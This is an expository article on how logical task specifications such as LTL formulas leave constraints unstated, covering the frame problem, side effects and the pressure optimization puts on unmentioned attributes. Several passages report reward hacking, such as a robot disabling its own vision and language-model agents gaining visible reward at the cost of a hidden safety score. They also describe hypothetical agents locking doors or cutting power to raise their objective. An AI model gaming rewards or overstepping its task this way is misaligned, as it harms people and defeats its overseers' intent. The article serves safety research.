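# Omitted Constraints and Side Effects in Logical Task Specifications

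## What a logical objective says and what it leaves open

A logical task specification, or logical objective, is a formula that an agent's behavior must make true. An engineer who wants a robot to deliver a parcel can write the condition "at some point the parcel reaches its addressee" in a formal language, and software then searches for behavior that meets it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Engineers long used it mainly to check hardware and software designs. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, later began using it to assign tasks. A formula places no limits on how the agent handles anything it does not mention, and people who write formulas often leave out conditions that matter to them.

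Reinforcement learning normally uses a numerical reward instead of a logical objective. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) motivates the move to logic with a small example in which no size of penalty for bad outcomes produces the right behavior. An agent can reach its goal by two routes. The sure route passes through a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table. The risky route avoids bad states unless the agent slips, which happens with probability p and leaves it in a bad state forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the risky route is right for any p below 1.

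Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and future rewards and penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. At p = 0.3, no value of r does, because staying in a bad state forever carries a total discounted penalty of 5r. The risky route therefore has an expected penalty of 1.5r, compared with r for the sure route, and raising r widens the gap. The formula "no bad state until the goal" ranks the two routes correctly in both cases.

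### Traces and the four operators

For a courier robot in an office, a state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot is, what it holds, and the condition of every object. A formula refers to states only through atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "delivered", "intact" (for a vase in the corridor) and "clear" (for the fire door). A labeling function gives each state a label, which is the set of propositions true in it. As the robot acts, the world passes through a series of states, and the corresponding series of labels is the trace.

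A trace can record very little of what happens in a run. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid that researchers use for experiments. The agent starts on an unmarked cell, steps onto the coffee machine, steps back and walks two cells down to the office. The trace of that run is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, which leaves out everything else about the walk.

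The standard model of the robot's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can involve randomness and can depend on what has happened so far.

LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

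| Formula | Meaning | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| G intact | "intact" holds at every step | The vase never breaks |
| F delivered | "delivered" holds at some step, now or later | The parcel arrives eventually |
| X clear | "clear" holds at the next step | One step from now, nothing blocks the fire door |
| holding U delivered | "delivered" holds at some step, and "holding" at every step before it | The robot keeps hold of the parcel until it arrives |

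The temporal operators X (next) and U (until) would be enough, because F (eventually) and G (always) can be defined from U. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, define F delivered as "true U delivered" and G intact as "not F(not intact)". Operators can also be nested, so F(collected and F delivered) requires the robot to collect the parcel at some point and to deliver it then or later.

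The courier's whole objective will be F delivered.

### Pass or fail

A formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, but does not rank the traces within either group. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. It treats an LTL formula as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to each trace, and ranks policies by the expected value of that function. This value is the satisfaction probability, the chance that the trace a policy produces makes the formula true. For the courier, a delivery at step 10 with the vase intact and a delivery at step 500 with the vase broken both score 1. Two policies that each deliver with probability 0.98 rank equally, regardless of what else they do.

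This scoring is severe on the conditions that a formula does mention. If the objective were G intact over an endless run, and the robot had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking the vase at each step, the satisfaction probability would be zero because the vase would eventually break. Littman and colleagues show that learning can fail with such a formula, because no finite number of trials is guaranteed to distinguish a perfectly safe action from an almost safe one.

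Some versions of LTL measure how well a formula is satisfied. Standard LTL treats the requirement that every request eventually gets a response as equally satisfied by prompt and very late responses. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) presents a logic that gives each formula a value between 0 and 1, which falls with waiting time. Under one of the paper's discounting functions, 1/(i+1) for a delay of i steps, a delivery after four steps would be worth 0.2 and one after nine steps 0.1. This helps an author who cares about speed, but it doesn't protect the vase, because a formula's value depends only on the values of its parts, and none of those parts says that the vase is intact.

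### From formula to policy

Most methods begin by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it receives labels one at a time. The automaton for F delivered needs two states, "pending" and "done". It starts in "pending", moves to "done" at the first label that contains "delivered", and stays there.

The software then pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton, which gives the combined model a memory of what has already happened. If the task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office, standing in the office counts as success only after a visit to the coffee machine, and the robot's position alone does not show whether it has been there. In the combined model, the robot satisfies the formula by reaching "done" or, for formulas about endless behavior, by returning to certain accepting states again and again. If the transition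 probabilities are known, a planner can compute a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Otherwise, a learning algorithm receives reward for reaching accepting states. Shao and Kwiatkowska train policies by learning, then use PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities from a model of the system, to compute how often each policy satisfies its formula.

In the worst case, the computation needed to translate a specification into an automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of propositions. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) avoids this by dropping the explicit automaton. One neural network learns to estimate, partway through a run, the chance that the run will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features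 as part of its input. The predictor's training labels are still a yes or no for satisfaction, so with or without an automaton, training gives the agent no information about a condition that the specification's author had in mind but did not write.

### How much F delivered permits

Suppose the courier's vocabulary has 20 propositions and the run ends on delivery. A description of the final state marks each proposition true or false, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible descriptions. The objective fixes one proposition and leaves 19 free, so 2¹⁹ = 524,288 descriptions satisfy it. A quarter of those, 131,072, have both an intact vase and a clear fire door. The other 393,216 satisfy the objective equally well, even though each includes a broken vase, a blocked fire door or both.

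These counts of descriptions don't measure how likely each outcome is. Many combinations are physically impossible, and a robot that takes the obvious path to the right desk may disturb nothing. Whether the robot tends to cause damage depends on whether damage makes delivery easier or more certain.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an environment close to this example, an office grid in which a robot delivers coffee and mail and breaks any decoration it steps on. The paper states tasks as reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. The coffee task gives a reward of 1 when the robot brings coffee to the office, and it ends with no reward if the robot steps on a decoration first. The decorations are safe because the designers defined a proposition for them and wrote "not on a decoration" into the machine's conditions. Without that phrase and the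 branch for breakage, the robot would get the same reward for walking straight through the decorations.

### Side effects and omitted constraints

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its goal did not call for. An omitted constraint is a condition the author wanted to hold but did not write into the specification. The two often occur together, as with the vase, but either can occur alone. If the courier nudges a chair that nobody cares about, it causes a side effect, but no constraint is missing. If the author wanted the parcel to arrive before noon and wrote only F delivered, a late delivery violates an omitted constraint without causing a side effect.

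The problem entered AI safety under the name "side effects". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot may be able to damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. They wrote that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". In a footnote, they connected this with the frame problem, the difficulty of saying briefly that everything not mentioned stays the same.

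Amodei and colleagues wrote about rewards, but their argument applies almost unchanged to formulas, since leaving the vase out of a formula is like giving it no weight in a reward. They also distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. In the vase case, by contrast, the agent does move the box across the room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the missing part as "implicit safety constraints" on the goal and includes a box-pushing puzzle built around irreversible side effects.

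Later definitions differ in which effects they count. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) restrict the term "negative side effects" to undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. These effects can come from gaps in the agent's model of the world as well as gaps in its objective. They observe that effects that don't harm the task are typically hard to identify at design time. An omitted constraint usually produces effects of this kind, because the formula is still satisfied. Some side effects are also acceptable. In the textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* (artint.info), a delivery robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants, so forbidding every side effect might rule out the delivery.

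### Other ways for the vase to break

A vase may get broken because the author wrote the clause protecting it wrongly, rather than forgetting it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes studies in which people translated English sentences into LTL. In two groups of students from a university logic course, 47% of the answers were wrong. Among researchers who had used or studied LTL before, the figure was 28%, though from only 58 answers. The most common error was a missing G. An author who writes "intact" instead of "G intact" protects the vase only at the first step. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) continues this work with a catalog of such errors and tests for various groups of users.

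Miswriting a constraint, unlike omitting one, leaves text that a reviewer can check against the intention. But the two errors are not always easy to separate. Some students in the 2022 study assumed that variables keep their values unless the formula changes them. LTL has no such rule, so an author who believes this will omit the clauses needed to keep those values unchanged and will think the formula is complete.

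The sensors may also be at fault. Even if the courier's formula correctly included G intact, the robot could still break the vase and carry on because its camera registers the vase as whole. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labeling function, which real sensors rarely provide. Their own method works with probabilities that an event occurred. A false label does not always matter. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a sensor that detects coffee where there is water, in a task that accepts either drink, so the rewards are the same. When a false label does matter, the specification already contains the right condition, and the fix is to improve the sensing or how the agent handles uncertainty about it.

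An omission is harder to repair when the vocabulary has no proposition for the harm. If none of the courier's 20 propositions describes scratches on the floor, two otherwise identical runs produce the same trace even if only one scratches the floor. Every formula over those propositions then has the same value on both runs, so no added clause can distinguish them.

The choice of vocabulary limits which constraints an author can write. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) offers a robot-arm task in two versions. In one, the propositions record only which colored regions the grippers have reached. The other adds separate propositions for the rest of the arm. With the grippers-only vocabulary, an author can forbid the grippers to enter the green region but cannot write a formula that keeps the elbow out of it.

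## The frame problem in writing specifications

Even an author with a proposition for every possible harm would have a lot to write, because most tasks should change a few facts and leave all the others alone, and there can be an enormous number of others. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in 1969 while using logic to describe what actions do. They wanted to prove that a person could start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialing it, so they wrote axioms for the preconditions and effects of both actions. The proof failed because, as Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, the axioms did not guarantee that the caller's telephone would still be there after the number was looked up.

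McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number leaves the caller's possessions and the other person's location unchanged. A frame axiom is an explicit statement that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged, and a fluent is a fact whose truth can change over time. Most actions leave most fluents unchanged, so m actions and n fluents require close to m times n frame axioms. For example, 20 actions and 50 fluents form 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 pairs involve a change and the other 960 each need a frame axiom.

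*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difficulty with just two axioms, which state that painting an object gives it a new color and moving it gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, these axioms prove that the object ends up in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its color. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every case the axioms allow, even implausible ones. *Computing change and specificity with equational logic programs* (Hölldobler and Thielscher, 1995) gives the example of a Chinese vase on a table in an antique shop. With only an axiom for the effect of loading a gun, nobody can prove that the vase is still on the table after someone loads one.

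### Enrolling a student

Software engineers meet the same problem when they specify procedures. They usually write a contract, with a precondition that must hold when the procedure starts and a postcondition that must hold when it ends. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter, 1995) discusses a procedure named enrolInCourse, which adds a student to a course. In a simplified version, the database records who is in which course (EnrolledIn), how many students each course has (size), and which courses each student has finished (CourseCompleted). A prime marks a value after the procedure has run.

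- Precondition: size(crs) is below the class limit, student st is not yet in course crs, and st has completed its prerequisites.
- Postcondition: EnrolledIn′(st, crs) and size′(crs) = size(crs) + 1.

Logically, this postcondition permits any final state in which the student has joined the course and the head count has risen by one, though people tend to read it as also requiring that nothing else change. An implementation could add the student, update the head count, and also alter CourseCompleted to mark every course in the catalog as completed for that student. No university would want this, but it meets the contract. So does an implementation that also removes everyone's completed courses from the database.

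Verification software may have to pick a final state on its own, so unintended side effects can occur without malice or carelessness. In *Extracting Frame Conditions from Operation Contracts*, Niemann, Hilken and colleagues give the example of a phone whose music app has an operation playNextSong. The postcondition requires the song counter to go up by one and the speaker to play the song at the new position. It permits a result in which the speaker plays the next song, but also one in which the phone acquires a new speaker set to a different volume, an extra song appears in the playlist, and the phone's credit drops from 10 to 7.

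To enforce the tight reading of enrolInCourse, the author has to write out every frame axiom:

| Clause of the full postcondition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| EnrolledIn′(st, crs) | The student joins the course |
| size′(crs) = size(crs) + 1 | The head count rises by one |
| EnrolledIn′(s, c) ⇔ EnrolledIn(s, c), for every other pair of student s and course c | No other enrollment changes |
| size′(c) = size(c), for every course c other than crs | No other head count changes |
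| CourseCompleted′(s, c) ⇔ CourseCompleted(s, c), for all s and c | No record of completed courses changes |

Three of the five clauses describe changes that do not happen. If the university later adds a table of fees, this procedure will need a sixth clause, and every other procedure that should leave fees unchanged will need a new clause too.

### Conditional cases and combined specifications

Procedures with conditions need more frame axioms. Suppose that a student who applies to a full course goes on a waiting list. When there is room, the procedure changes EnrolledIn and size, and the author must state that the waiting list, CourseCompleted, and the remaining entries of EnrolledIn and size stay the same. When the course is full, the procedure changes the waiting list, and the author must state that its other entries and all of EnrolledIn, size and CourseCompleted stay the same. The three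 effects therefore require eight frame axioms. Each further yes-or-no condition can double the number of cases, and each case needs its own set of frame axioms.

Frame axioms also make it hard to combine specifications. Suppose the billing office writes its own contract for enrolInCourse, which requires the student's balance to rise by the course fee and EnrolledIn, size and CourseCompleted to stay the same. Each contract is a reasonable description of one office's part of the job, but no program can satisfy both. Together they require the student to be in the course afterward and EnrolledIn to be the same as before, when the student was not in it. Without their frame axioms, the two contracts could be combined, but each would then permit damage to the other office's records.

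The same clash arises in object-oriented programming, where a specialized class inherits the procedures of a general one and adds further effects. In *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*, Borgida (1992) found that most desirable features of a specification language with inheritance have difficulties with frame axioms. Borgida divides the proposed remedies into notations that abbreviate the axioms and languages whose semantics supplies them automatically.

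### Listing what may change

The most common abbreviation is a clause that lists what a procedure may modify and requires everything else to stay the same. The specification languages Larch and COLD have such clauses, and VDM specifications declare which variables a procedure may only read and which it may write. For enrolInCourse, the line "modifies EnrolledIn, size" replaces the last row of the table and also covers any tables the university adds later. Z specifications usually list what stays the same instead, in equations such as CourseCompleted′ = CourseCompleted, with the symbol Ξ as shorthand for a whole block of unchanged state.

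A modifies clause is coarse, however. Permission to modify EnrolledIn covers the whole relation, so an implementation could add the new student and expel everyone else. The author still has to write the third and fourth rows of the table. Programmers who use Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, have the same problem with arrays. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) has a language model write Dafny contracts, with instructions to consider which parts of a modified array change and which do not. A modifies clause is also too permissive for conditional procedures. If it lists the waiting list because one branch needs to change it, the other branch may change it too. Niemann and colleagues describe a notation for attaching the permission to a condition, which is more precise but makes it harder to work out the right clauses.

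The frame clause also has to be correct, and current tools often get it wrong. *AutoFraming* (2026) compared tools that use language models to write contracts for C code. Preguss, an earlier tool, avoided frame errors in only 28 functions (33.3%) in one test set. The frame clauses were often missing, incomplete or imprecise even when the rest of the contract was useful for verification. The paper's own method works out which memory locations a function writes to before the model drafts the rest of the contract, and its success rate was above 90%. Passing a verifier does not protect against a missing clause, because code can verify against a specification that is too weak for the intended behavior, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out about Dafny.

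A general rule that anything the postcondition does not mention stays the same works for the phone's credit, but it fails when a change that the postcondition does mention forces another that it doesn't. In the phone model, an operation moves read messages from the inbox to the trash. Its postcondition adds them to the trash but does not state that they leave the inbox. They have to leave because a separate invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, prevents a message from being in both places at once. The general rule would keep them in the inbox, so no implementation could satisfy the contract. Niemann and colleagues address this with a tool that sorts the properties of a model into those an operation clearly changes, those it clearly leaves alone, and ambiguous ones, which a person must decide.

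### Listing what can cause a change

Another way to shorten the axioms is to organize them by fluent. For each kind of change, the specification lists the actions that can produce it, instead of listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. Schubert calls these lists explanation closure axioms and credits the method to Andrew Haas. In Schubert's example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, then it put the object down or dropped it. Walking across the room is neither of these actions, so a robot that walks across the room with a box still holds the box. The same axiom covers painting, speaking and every other action that does not affect the robot's grip.

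This approach needs fewer axioms because few actions change any given fluent, whereas each action leaves many fluents unchanged. In the example with 20 actions and 50 fluents, each fluent needs two closure axioms, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, which makes 100 axioms instead of 960. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter adapted the idea to procedures. A single statement that CourseCompleted changes only when someone records a result would rule out changes to it by enrolInCourse or any other procedure that does not record a result. It would also remove the clash between the registry and the billing office, because neither would need frame axioms in its own contract. However, anyone who adds a new way of changing a relation has to revise that relation's closure axiom.

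Closure axioms can leave a question open when the facts do not settle it. Suppose a robot drops a cup and does not know whether the cup is fragile. The effect axiom is that a fragile object breaks when dropped, and the closure axiom is that an object breaks only if the robot drops it. Together they correctly leave open whether the cup broke. Schubert points out that a method that assumes as little change as possible would imply that the cup is intact, and hence that it was not fragile, with no evidence for either. Schubert's own method suits closed settings with known agents, but in everyday life the standard explanations for a change occasionally fail.

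Reiter combined effects and closure into one formula per fluent, the successor state axiom. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, gives its general form, which for a fluent F, an action a and a situation s is

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here do(a, s) is the situation after the action, γ⁺ covers all the circumstances in which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers all those in which an action makes it false. F holds afterward exactly when either the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. If neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ applies, the formula reduces to F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s), as a frame axiom would have provided.

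In Thielscher's example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To prove that the tea killed her, one must first show that she was alive when she drank it. In the axiom for being alive, the only entry under γ⁻, the conditions that make the fact false, is drinking something poisoned. Mixing milk into tea is not drinking, so the axiom implies that she is still alive after the mixing and dies when she drinks the tea, without a separate frame axiom. A computer still has to carry each fact forward through each action, which Thielscher calls the inferential frame problem. Carrying 50 facts through 10 actions one at a time takes 500 steps.

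The shorter notation depends on complete lists of causes. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* describes the ideal as a systematic procedure that generates all the frame axioms from a complete set of effect axioms. If an effect is missing from that set, the procedure will produce a false frame axiom in its place. Indirect effects, which a later section covers, are especially easy to miss.

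### The frame default and the Yale shooting problem

Reiter had earlier proposed a solution that does not need a closed list of causes. It uses default rules, which he introduced in 1980 and which permit a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. The frame default, one such rule, lets a reasoner conclude that a fact still holds after an action if it held before and the conclusion is consistent with everything else. Lifschitz illustrates this in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* with people in a room. Alice is inside, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. The reasoner concludes from the effect axiom that Bob is now inside, and from the frame default that Alice still is. A matching default for facts that were false before the action lets it conclude that Carol is still outside. That default does not apply to Bob, because the conclusion that he is still outside would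 contradict the effect axiom.

Ordinary logic can't express default rules, because adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. Someone who assumes that moving an object leaves its color unchanged must be able to withdraw that conclusion after learning that the object landed in a pot of paint. Default rules allow this, and so does an alternative that McCarthy developed. In his approach, facts persist through events except in "abnormal" cases, and a reasoner accepts whatever is true in every model with a minimal set of abnormal cases.

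Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested McCarthy's method on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a living person. The axioms state that loading a gun makes it loaded and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them. The expected outcome, in which the person dies, contains one abnormality, because being alive does not persist through the shot. The axioms also allow an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, without explanation, and the person lives. This outcome also contains one abnormality, because being loaded does not persist through the wait. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal, and the logic cannot determine whether the person dies.

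Assuming normality from the earliest moment onward gives the intended story, in which the gun stays loaded and the abnormality comes as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott noted that a more elaborate logic could include this preference for late abnormalities, but objected that the preference would then be the real theory of how facts persist and the logic would only restate it. They also reproduced the failure in Reiter's default logic, and many researchers took this as evidence against the frame default.

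Lifschitz argues that the evidence was weaker than it looked. Hanks and McDermott's version in default logic used a rule for assuming that things are not abnormal instead of Reiter's frame default, which nobody had yet tried on a specific domain. In 1987, when the frame default's prospects looked worst, two researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave like Reiter's defaults, so programmers had unknowingly been running a partial implementation of default logic for years. Prolog treats "not p" as established when it fails to prove p.

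This connection also changed how people wrote effects. In ordinary logic, "shooting with a loaded gun kills" also implies that if the person is alive after the shot, the gun was not loaded. The unwanted Yale story depends on that backward inference. In a logic program, the effect becomes a one-way rule that derives the death from the loaded gun and the shot. No rule then leads to an unloaded gun after the wait, so by the frame default the gun stays loaded and the person dies. Programs called answer set solvers later made it practical to compute with such rules. By 2001, engineers had used a version of the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver after several parts of its control system failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

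### Predicting changes and forbidding them

A planner for the office courier takes two inputs, a model of the world and an objective. A frame assumption in the model is a prediction that an action leaves some fact unchanged. A similar clause in the objective is a requirement on the agent's behavior. The frame axioms in the contract for enrolInCourse are requirements, because a programmer whose code alters CourseCompleted has broken the contract. Frame axioms about looking up telephone numbers are predictions, which help the caller plan but do not forbid throwing the telephone away.

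Suppose the courier can reach the addressee through the corridor, where it would knock over the vase, or by a detour. Suppose also that its model has a correct successor state axiom, under which the vase is intact after an action if it was intact before and the action was not driving through the corridor. The planner can then predict that the vase breaks on one route and stays intact on the other. Both routes satisfy F delivered, so the planner may return either. The model also needs frame assumptions for the delivery, because without them the planner could not show that the courier still holds the parcel after driving down a hallway.

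Putting the requirement in the model instead of the objective can do harm. An author who wants to protect the vase might add "every action leaves the vase intact" to the model. The planner will then wrongly predict that the vase survives the drive through the corridor. Even if the objective includes G intact, the corridor route will provably satisfy it in the model, and the robot will break the vase when it takes that route.

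Work on side effects in reinforcement learning gives another reason to distinguish the frame problem from the side effects problem. A Markov decision process specifies the probability of each complete next state, so it has no missing frame axioms, yet agents in such environments still cause side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines the frame problem as how to specify what an action does not change, and the side effects problem as how to avoid unnecessary changes. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call side effect avoidance "a version" of the frame problem because penalizing every bad effect individually is impractical. The comparison is fair with respect to the specification writer's workload, since both problems involve a list too long to write out.

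The shortcuts for prediction do not work for specifications, though. Under the frame default, a reasoner assumes that the vase stays intact unless something contradicts that assumption. If the plan is to drive through the vase, the reasoner correctly drops the assumption and predicts a broken vase. A constraint on the courier must instead rule out the plan, so the author must put it in the objective, for instance as an inertia clause, which requires a fact to keep its value or return to it.

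## What optimization does with unmentioned conditions

Since F delivered allows both the corridor with the vase and the detour, the courier's route depends on how its software chooses among policies. If the two routes are equally likely to succeed, they score equally on the objective, and something else determines the choice. If going through the vase makes delivery even slightly more likely, the optimal policy does so.

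### Indifference

Suppose both routes succeed with certainty, the corridor in 10 steps and the detour in 14. If the planner keeps the first optimal policy it finds, the order in which its code lists the actions determines which route the robot takes, and so whether the vase is broken. If the engineers have set the planner to prefer shorter paths among equals, it will choose the corridor. That preference is sensible, since F delivered alone would let the robot wander for an hour first, but it leads the planner to choose the route that endangers the vase whenever the careful route is longer.

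Formal models also need a rule for ties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that has a fixed, numbered list of possible outcome distributions and chooses the tied one with the lowest number. The numbering does not depend on what the designer wants.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer more generally, as anything that shifts probability toward high-scoring states as its power grows. Its main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is the optimizer's power, then rescales the results to sum to 1. States with equal scores therefore keep the same relative probabilities, however large k becomes. If the 524,288 descriptions that satisfy the courier's objective start out equally likely, a powerful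 Boltzmann optimizer ends up with an intact vase and a clear fire door only a quarter of the time. If the starting distribution comes from an office where deliveries rarely break anything, the optimizer will rarely break anything either. Another optimizer in the paper immediately puts all its probability on a single highest-scoring state, which for the courier's objective could be any of the 524,288.

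### Pressure

Now suppose the courier works outdoors. The garden path leads to delivery with probability 0.97, because the gate is sometimes locked, and a route through a flower bed does so with probability 0.98. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying its specification crosses the flower bed every time, which delivers an average of one more parcel per 100 attempts. It would make the same choice if the route led through a greenhouse, because it compares only the probabilities of delivery and ignores any damage that the specification doesn't mention.

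Reducing a small failure rate matters more when a requirement must hold for a long time. A robot that must "stay safe for 1,000 steps" and has a failure rate of 0.001 per step succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 raises this to about 0.90. Over 10 steps, the same change would raise it only from 0.990 to 0.999. Any method of lowering the rate counts toward the objective. Driving more slowly might work, but so might locking the corridor doors so that nobody can walk into the robot, or cutting the power to other machines.

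Even F delivered can give the robot a reason to keep acting after it hands over the parcel, if it cannot be sure that it reached the right person. Say the first attempt is correct with probability 0.96, and each later check finds and corrects half of the remaining errors. The probability rises to 0.98, 0.99, 0.995 and so on without ever reaching 1, so a robot that maximizes it and has no other task keeps going back to the addressee to check. If the robot could observe the label "delivered" perfectly, its automaton would move to "done" and no further action could raise the probability.

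Language models show a similar pattern with rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds puzzles into text tasks in which the agent sees a reward but not a second score that measures safety. Without any training on the tasks, models earned high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden score. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled on high-reward strategies before they found safer ones. The hidden score corresponds to an omitted constraint, though the visible objective is a reward and not a formula.

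### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the best-known mathematical account of this pressure. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

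Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the loss with a two-attribute example. Utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the robot raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0. Starting from x = y = 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

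The loss would be much larger if beauty could fall further. With a lower bound of −100 instead of 0, the robot would drive y to −100 to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end near −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for such losses, which is that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact for every utility level u. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or lowers utility below u. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, optimization pushes utility below u if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum.

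Mentioning an attribute in the proxy does not always protect it. Suppose the proxy in Neth's example is x + wy, where w is a small weight on beauty. For any w below 1/19, the robot still reduces beauty to 0, because a unit of resources raises the proxy more when it goes to happiness. Cross and colleagues study proxies of this sort, which rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates, and find conditions under which some of these proxies are catastrophic.

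### Objections to the model

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough. For example, starting from x = y = 2, the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25 even though the condition holds. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though the robot can still drive beauty to 0 under such a function.

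Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. It holds at x = y = 3 and fails at x = y = 2, which matches the outcomes in the two cases. It is also easier to check against a real decision, since one only has to judge whether losing something entirely would be worse than the status quo. But neither Actual Balance nor the condition it replaces determines how soon the harm comes, and a robot that stops early may do only good.

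One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected, on the paper's NeurIPS page, that its assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". The objection matters most for logical objectives, which often stop increasing.

### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether a person can avoid the loss by replacing the proxy at regular intervals or switching the robot off. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because the robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person had time to react.

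The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can use for mentioned ones. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent. At x = 4 and y = 2, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the person would give the robot a proxy for beauty. Utility rises as the robot trades happiness for beauty, and the person should stop it when both reach 3.32. Updating the proxy this way guarantees improvement as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. If the robot also holds all unmentioned attributes constant, and each proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best feasible state.

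Neth and a NeurIPS reviewer point out that someone who could compute these sensitivities would already know the true utility function, and could give the robot that function instead. The reviewer also doubts that holding attributes constant is desirable. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the robot would have to keep cutting it back.

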